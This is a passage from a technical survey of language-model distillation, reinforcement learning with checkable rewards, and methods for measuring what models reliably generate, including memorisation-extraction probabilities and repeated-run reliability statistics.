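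The fall in teacher accuracy does not predict the student's progress very well. Qwen3-4B lost far more accuracy on student prefixes than the DeepSeek teacher did, yet its student gained 19 points. A teacher that can no longer complete a student's solution correctly may still provide a useful training signal for the next token. Zhang and colleagues did not test the teachers on equally long prefixes that the teachers had written, so they cannot separate the effect of the student's writing from the effect of a long or difficult context. They ran each training experiment only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

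Wang, Yan and colleagues limit how far the student can stray. Their program checks each step of the student's reasoning and intervenes when the teacher assigns a step too low a probability. The threshold is more lenient where the teacher's prediction is uncertain, since several continuations may then be reasonable. The teacher then generates a new continuation from the last point where the reasoning looked sound. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the teacher's correction after it, so the student can learn to correct itself. Wang, Yan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 3 percent on reasoning tasks.

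### The comparison with well-tuned off-policy training

Many papers report that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Xie and colleagues asked how much of that advantage remains when both methods get equal care. They took four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained experts from each by reinforcement learning, and then used those experts to teach a fresh copy of the original model. One group of experts covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered household chores in a text-based simulation, online shopping and database queries, all of which take many steps.

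They compared four methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains on the tokens in the expert's answers.
- *Soft distillation* uses the same answers but trains on the expert's whole distribution at each position.
- The *hybrid* method has the student write each response, but keeps the earlier turns of a conversation as the expert wrote them.
- *On-policy distillation* has the student write everything and act in the live environment.

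The researchers tried up to five learning rates for every method, model and group of experts. They kept only expert answers that solved the task. Their main measure is *recovery*, the student's improvement as a share of the experts' improvement. If the starting model scores 60, the expert 80 and the student 79, recovery is 95 percent.

| Method | Average recovery | Change on other tests, in points | GPU-hours, mixed tasks | GPU-hours, many-step tasks |
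|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.0% | −3.6 | 26 | 18 |
| Soft distillation | 97.0% | −4.0 | 52 | 26 |
| Hybrid | 96.6% | −3.3 | 161 | 356 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.4% | −2.5 | 383 | 416 |

The first two columns are averages over all four models and both groups of experts, and the GPU-hours are for Qwen3-8B. Across eleven benchmarks, no method had a consistent advantage in recovery. On-policy distillation did slightly less damage to skills outside the experts' areas, but it needed more GPU-hours than supervised fine-tuning: 14.8 times as many on the mixed tasks and 23.1 times as many on the many-step tasks.

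These ratios leave out the GPU time needed to generate the experts' answers for supervised fine-tuning, which was 13.6 and 45.3 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B. Counting all of that time toward a single fine-tuning run reduces the ratios to about 9.7 and 6.6. However, a developer can reuse the same answers for many runs, whereas on-policy distillation has to generate new ones for each run.

Tuning the learning rate and removing failed expert answers made supervised fine-tuning competitive. The choice of learning rate alone changed its validation score by up to 11.3 points. Removing failed expert answers raised its recovery by about 7 points, compared with at most 1.6 points for the hybrid and on-policy methods.

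Xie and colleagues then went back to four published comparisons, which appeared in papers on methods called Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. They tuned both sides and gave supervised fine-tuning only successful teacher answers:

| Earlier comparison | Published lead of on-policy training | Lead in the new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 points | 0.5 points |
| SKD | 6.6 points | 2.8 points |
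| TCOD | 34.3 points | 2.8 points |
| ReOPD | 6.0 points | 0.1 points |

The change is largest for TCOD, whose student models do chores in a simulated household. The published score for supervised fine-tuning was 28.8 percent, but a first attempt to reproduce it already gave 65.7. Xie and colleagues trained on every action in an episode, while the software by default trains on only the last message. They also found that supervised fine-tuning in SKD's code trained the student to predict the prompt as well.

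The reruns show that weak baselines accounted for most of the reported advantage of on-policy training, though it still came out ahead in all four cases.

### Why the teacher's text can be enough

An appendix by Xie and colleagues explains how off-policy training can keep up despite exposure bias. Let L be the forward KL between expert and student, added up over all the tokens of the expert's answers. By the chain rule, L is also the forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers. A standard inequality then limits how far their success rates can differ:

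difference in success rate ≤ √(L / 2)

The same limit holds if L is the reverse KL on the student's own answers, so a sufficiently small loss on either model's text keeps the two models' success rates close. If L is 0.02, those rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, however long the answers are.

But a total of 0.02 over 1,000 tokens is an average of only 0.00002 per token. At 0.001 per token, the limit rises to 71 points, which rules out very little. The inequality explains why off-policy training can work, but it does not predict results as close as those in the experiments.

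The shared starting point probably helps. An expert here is the same network as the student with somewhat different weights, so some setting of the student's weights reproduces that expert exactly. Foster and colleagues needed this condition for their length-independent result. The two models' predictions may also be close to begin with, in which case the direction of the KL hardly matters. Xie and colleagues show that if the models' probabilities for every token at a position differ by at most a factor of 1.1, so do the forward and reverse KL at that position.

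A larger teacher breaks this condition. When 8-billion-parameter experts taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters, the methods no longer performed alike:

| Method | Recovery, mixed tasks | Recovery, many-step tasks | Change on other tests, mixed | Change on other tests, many-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.5% | 99.3% | −9.2 | −14.8 |
| Soft distillation | 88.6% | 93.0% | −8.4 | −11.7 |
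| Hybrid | 80.9% | 78.9% | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 77.4% | 73.3% | −2.3 | −3.3 |

If exposure bias were the main obstacle, off-policy training should have done worst here, because the student cannot copy the larger expert exactly. Instead, the student recovered more of the experts' skills with off-policy training than with on-policy distillation, but it also lost more of its other abilities. The result comes from one student and one family of models, and no model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models may have good reasons to choose differently.

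### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, with a program in place of the teacher. The program checks whether the final answer to a math problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's reward is compared with the average. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer's tokens with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each wrong answer's tokens with a weight of 0.25.

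This process uses no reference prefixes. A model that recovers from a mistake and reaches the right result gets the full reward, so training can also strengthen the recovery. Zhang and colleagues trained their teacher models this way to continue from student prefixes.

The gains can be very large. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-4B's success rate at online shopping from 1.6 to 79.6 percent. But when every sampled answer fails, all rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore used teacher-forced distillation to make their compressed models capable of some correct answers before applying rewards.

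One explanation of how a model can improve without seeing any new text is *sharpening*, a term from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024). A model may be better at judging answers than at writing them, and training can then move probability towards answers that it already rates highly. In the simplest version, the model samples many answers and trains on the one it rates best. Afterwards it can write such an answer at the first attempt.

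On the Volvo B58 question, Gemma 2 never wrote the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", and when asked to judge answers, it rated the wrong "BMW Group" just as highly. Sharpening by that judgement would therefore teach it to say "BMW Group". If sharpening instead uses the model's total log-probability for the answer, it pushes the model towards its single most probable output, which for some models is empty.

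An external checker avoids the first of these errors because it would reject "BMW Group". But it cannot reward an answer that the model never samples. If the right answer has a probability of 0.001, a batch of eight samples contains it less than 1 percent of the time. Older translation experiments showed the same limit, with rewards doing little to raise words that the model initially ranked far down.

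The rise in shopping success does not show whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. The starting model occasionally succeeded, so training may have made a rare behaviour common or taught the model something new.

### Scoring and generation before and after training

Most of these studies report only how many tasks the model solves. That shows whether generation improved, but not whether the gap between scoring and generation narrowed, since scoring may have improved as much.

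Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring both sides. Nine of their tests ask multiple-choice questions and score the options by probability, while the mathematics and programming tests require written answers. Averaged over all models and bit widths, the compressed models reached these shares of the uncompressed models' results:

| | Scored questions | Scored questions, counted from the rounded models | Generated mathematics |
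|---|---|---|---|
| After teacher-forced distillation | 88% | 66% | 35% |
| After on-policy training | 92% | 77% | 70% |

The middle column corrects for guessing. The crudely rounded models could write hardly any correct solutions but still scored about 35 percent on the multiple-choice questions, close to chance. If we count only the improvement over these models' scores, the difference between scored questions and generated mathematics shrinks from 31 points to 7. This is good evidence that the training helped generation more than scoring. But the two columns cover different questions, so the remaining difference may have nothing to do with how the model answers.

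Other studies compare the student with its teacher on the same task after two kinds of prefix, and their results conflict. *MiniLLM* reports lower exposure bias after on-policy training with reverse KL. *LLMR* (2024) reports high exposure bias after distillation with either forward or reverse KL. It uses the excess error measure of Arora and colleagues, with the teacher's probabilities as the true ones.

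Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, split the student's total error into its error after the teacher's prefixes and the extra error after its own. They trained only on the teacher's text and compared two objectives: matching the teacher's full distribution at each position, and mixing this with ordinary training on the single token the teacher chose.

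Mixing training on single tokens with training on the full distribution made the student imitate the teacher less well on the teacher's prefixes but perform better when it wrote by itself. A test on the teacher's prefixes alone would therefore have favoured the student that wrote worse. The proposed explanation is that training on single tokens discourages risky alternatives where a token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a calculation, while the full distribution preserves variety where several words would do, such as "great" or "excellent". Across seven pairs of teacher and student, the methods also outperformed on-policy baselines with about a tenth of the training compute.

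## How can one measure what a model reliably produces?

The most direct way is to have the model generate many outputs with the prompts and decoder that people will use, then count how many are right. Sometimes one scoring pass gives the same number with far less work. The right measure depends on the claim the tester wants to make.

### Start from the claim

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, studied how much of their training data language models can recite. In one example, they gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and examined the next 50. Three statements about this passage are true at once:

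- The model has almost certainly memorised it. The 50 tokens have a combined probability of 16.2 percent, which is enormous for a text of that length.
- The model's usual output is a different text. Greedy decoding follows the passage for 36 tokens, then takes another word because the right one ranks second.
- With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model recites the passage exactly in about one attempt in six.

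Each kind of claim has its own measure:

| Claim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The model has learned something | Scores, compared with scores for similar material it cannot have learned |
| The model normally gives this output | The output of the decoder in use |
| The model does this in a certain share of uses | Repeated sampling, or the score if only one exact text counts |

The comparison in the first row matters because a model can reproduce a text by predicting it well, without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of passages from its training data, compared with about 1.8 percent of passages written after its training. Prediction without memorization could therefore account for roughly a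 quarter of the exact matches on training passages.

For a claim about frequency, a generative test goes like this:

1. Collect prompts that resemble those in real use.
2. Run the model with the real decoder settings, and let each output end by itself. (Cutting answers at the target's length hid many failed edits in the tests of model editing.)
3. Grade the outputs, and have people check a sample of the grades.
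4. Repeat the runs, and report how often each prompt succeeded as well as the average.
5. Score the same items and compare the results one by one.

### When a score is a frequency

Under plain sampling, the teacher-forced score of an exact string is also its frequency, because the model can only write that string by going through each of its prefixes. If the probability is p, the chance that the string appears at least once in n independent attempts is

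1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a chance of at least q, the number of attempts has to be at least

log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.162, ten attempts give an 83 percent chance of seeing the passage, and 17 attempts give 95 percent. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched it. Scoring is especially useful for rare strings such as a leaked phone number. One pass can show that a string has a one-in-a-million probability, while sampling would take about three million attempts for a 95 percent chance of producing it.

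The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B recited 1.3 percent of 10,000 passages from a collection of company emails. With enough sampling, it could recite 9.04 percent. But the greedy figure is too high for someone who samples only a few times, because it took more than 17 attempts before 1.3 percent of the passages each had an even chance of appearing. The decoder also changed how two models ranked, with Pythia 1B reciting more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling, whatever the number of attempts.

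Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the method to 200 books and 14 models. Their program moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each stop it took 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and scored the other 50. The table shows how much of two books lay within at least one stretch that Llama 3.1 70B would recite with the given probability:

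| Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

These frequencies are for prompts copied from the book. They don't measure how often the model would recite *Harry Potter* to someone who asks for a story about a young wizard.

Scores can also reveal memorised text that will never appear in practice. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, using as a baseline a later book by the same author that the model could not have seen. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of the book, but only 12.3 percent would appear within 100,000 attempts with a probability of at least 95 percent. The least probable passages that still counted as memorised had a probability of about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts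 per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of producing a given one of them.

### When the formula does not apply

Beam search produces a given output either every time or never, whatever the output's probability. In their work on books, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and continued it with a beam of eight, 50 tokens at a time. They added only chapter headings where the model tried to stop, and the result was a nearly exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* book. Sampling would almost never produce this text. Even if every token had a probability of 99.9 percent, a text of 100,000 tokens would have a probability below 10⁻⁴³.

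A different temperature also changes the frequencies. Take a 50-token output in which each token has a probability of 0.9 and a single competitor has the other 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes this output in 0.5 percent of attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, each token's probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8 percent, and the model writes the output in 54 percent of attempts. Scoring still gives the right frequency if the program applies the temperature at every position before multiplying. This requires no further pass through the model, but the program can't do it from the total score alone.

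The third difficulty is that most claims are about meaning, and many strings can have the same meaning. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 1 13B recited a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with a probability of 0.143. When they also counted versions with up to five token edits, the probability was at least 0.716. For another passage, Llama 2 70B produced the exact text with a probability below 0.001, but produced a near-copy that differed in the spacing around a dash with a probability of 0.777.

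Scoring every acceptable version is usually impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token text has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced. Sampling avoids having to list them, but reliably estimating the probability of an event that occurs 0.1 percent of the time takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues instead ran a beam search and added up the probabilities of the near-copies it found. This gives a lower bound on the total probability of near-copies, using about as much computation as 20 samples. The method suits memorised text because its probable variants are very similar. Two correct translations may share hardly any words, so counting edits won't identify them, and the tester has to sample outputs and grade them.

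### Counting every verb the model might choose

Grammar sometimes allows a compromise, because the tester can list most of the relevant words, as Newman and colleagues did for verbs. With v₊ as the correct form of a verb, v₋ as the incorrect one and c as the sentence opening, their model-weighted score is

Σ P(v₊ | c) / Σ [P(v₊ | c) + P(v₋ | c)]

This score suits a claim about frequency. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable. It suits a claim about knowledge, since it gives full weight even to verbs the model would hardly ever write.

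| Model and sentence type | Usual pair test | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, simple sentences | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-2, phrase between subject and verb | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-2, clause after a verb like "said" | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| BERT, clause after a verb like "said" | 89% | 67% | 92% |

In the first two rows, the usual test overstated the models' performance on both measures. In the last two, it overstated how well the models apply the rule to arbitrary verbs and slightly understated how often they would write a correct form. Models mostly did better on the verbs they were likely to use. On one construction, BERT got less than 80 percent right among its least probable verbs but over 94 percent when Newman and colleagues left out the least probable tenth of its distribution.

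Some of GPT-2's errors may not be real. After "The officer", the word "experience" counts as a wrongly plural verb, but it could also be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". The tester also supplies the sentence opening, so even the weighted score does not measure how often the model would produce such an opening by itself.

### How many runs are enough?

If a model fails at rate f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 runs, this is 4.9 percent. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below an upper limit of about 1 percent. A model with a failure rate just below that limit would still fail nearly 10,000 times in a million uses. With only 20 runs, all successful, the limit is 14 percent.

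The choice of prompts must also match the claim. Running one prompt 300 times measures the failure rate for that prompt, while running 300 prompts drawn from real use measures the average failure rate in use.

Many applications need several successes in a row. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, chance of eight consecutive successes. If the 90 percent estimate comes from only 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between 82 and 95 percent, so the chance of eight successes could be anywhere from 20 to 66 percent.

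This calculation assumes a constant success rate, which is a poor assumption across different tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3 percent of runs. If it had that chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row about once in 48,000 tries. The actual runs give an estimated 46.9 percent chance of 20 straight successes, averaged over tasks. The model must succeed almost every time on some tasks and seldom or never on others, so the average success rate describes few of the tasks well.

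The average also hides differences between models. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 percent of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row was only 17.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest chance of doing so, at 47.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success but second in its chance of 20 successes in a row. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three when a model has to succeed in all three runs instead of at least one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only average success, too often from a single run.

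A common way to estimate the chance that a model succeeds k times in a row is to observe n runs and calculate the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain no failures. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible selections of eight runs contains no failures, so the estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 2.2 percent, whereas raising the observed success rate to the eighth power (0.8⁸) gives 17 percent. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but its estimates vary widely for a single task with ten runs. Seven successes give an estimate of 0 percent, nine give 20 percent and ten give 100 percent.

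### Comparing scoring and generation item by item

Two averages cannot show whether scoring and generation succeed on the same items, but a two-by-two table can. Here is one with made-up results for 100 items:

| | Right when generating | Wrong when generating |
|---|---|---|
| Right when scored | 70 | 15 |
| Wrong when scored | 5 | 10 |

The model gets 85 percent of items right when scored and 75 percent when generating. It generates a correct output for 82 percent of the items it passes when scored (70 of 85) and 33 percent of those it fails (5 of 15). The two measures therefore disagree on 20 items, 15 that the model passes only when scored and 5 that it passes only when generating. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time, so the model probably does perform better when scored.

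For the 15 items in the upper right, the model prefers the reference to its variant but writes something wrong. To find out why, the tester can supply the reference prefix and let the model continue. If the model then writes the right word, as it often did in the German pronoun experiments, its own prefix caused the error. If not, a word outside the pair may be more probable than both tested words. The tester should also read the outputs, since some may be correct answers that the grader rejected.

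In the five items in the lower left, the model ranks the pair wrongly but writes a correct output. This can happen when the reference contains wording the model would never use, as it did for the distilled translation systems. The model may also avoid the problem, for example by repeating a name instead of using a pronoun. When Subramonian and colleagues checked their automatic results by hand, they counted such continuations as correct because the continuations did not misgender anyone. For a claim about using the right pronoun, avoidance should be a separate category.

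An item can also land in either of these cells by chance. Running each item 20 times would distinguish an item the model gets right 18 times from one it never gets right.

### Graders and costs

Generated outputs need a grader, and graders make mistakes. In the misgendering study, two human annotators agreed on 96 percent of the pronoun labels in a sample of 200 continuations. For many models, the automatic grader agreed with the humans less often than that. Some of the agreement was also uninformative because the text was incoherent or repetitive.

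Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If a grader overlooks half of all failures, 300 runs with no detected failures only show that the true failure rate is below about 2 percent. If it wrongly rejects 2 percent of good outputs, a flawless model will seem to fail about six times in 300 runs.

Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to compare answers with the reference, because exact matching would treat "NYC" and "New York City" as different answers. They point out that their strictest measure, which requires every correct answer to rank above every wrong one, is very sensitive to mislabelled answers. One wrong label can change the result for a fact from perfect knowledge to failure, or the reverse.

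Their study also shows how much work repeated sampling takes. About 1,700 questions with 1,000 samples each make 1.7 million answers per model, and every distinct answer needed a label. To keep the work manageable, they tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters and used a single wording of each question. A generative test on all 12,000 ContraPro items with 300 runs each would take 3.6 million translations. One run per item is often enough to estimate an average over many items, but not to support a claim about any one of them.

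### When a discrimination test is the better tool

Small base models often don't produce answers worth grading. Suppose training raises the probability of the right word from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. Greedy decoding still returns something else, and 20 samples would probably not include the right word. A scoring test can detect this hundredfold improvement, so it is useful for comparing early versions of a model.

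Scoring is also better for constructions that hardly ever occur, because a model would almost never write them unprompted. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) discusses the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". People stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" as the main verb. They have less reason to stumble if "forgotten" replaces "kicked", since "forgotten" cannot be the main verb there. A model whose predictions resemble people's expectations should therefore give "found" a lower probability in the version with "kicked" than in the version with "forgotten".

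Finally, a tester may want to know how a model handles text it would not have written. For instance, nonsensical sentences can test whether a model applies a grammatical rule without help from familiar word combinations. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend human-written minimal pairs for testing this kind of robustness. They also advise researchers who use minimal pairs to draw conclusions about a model's knowledge to look for further evidence in a more natural setting.
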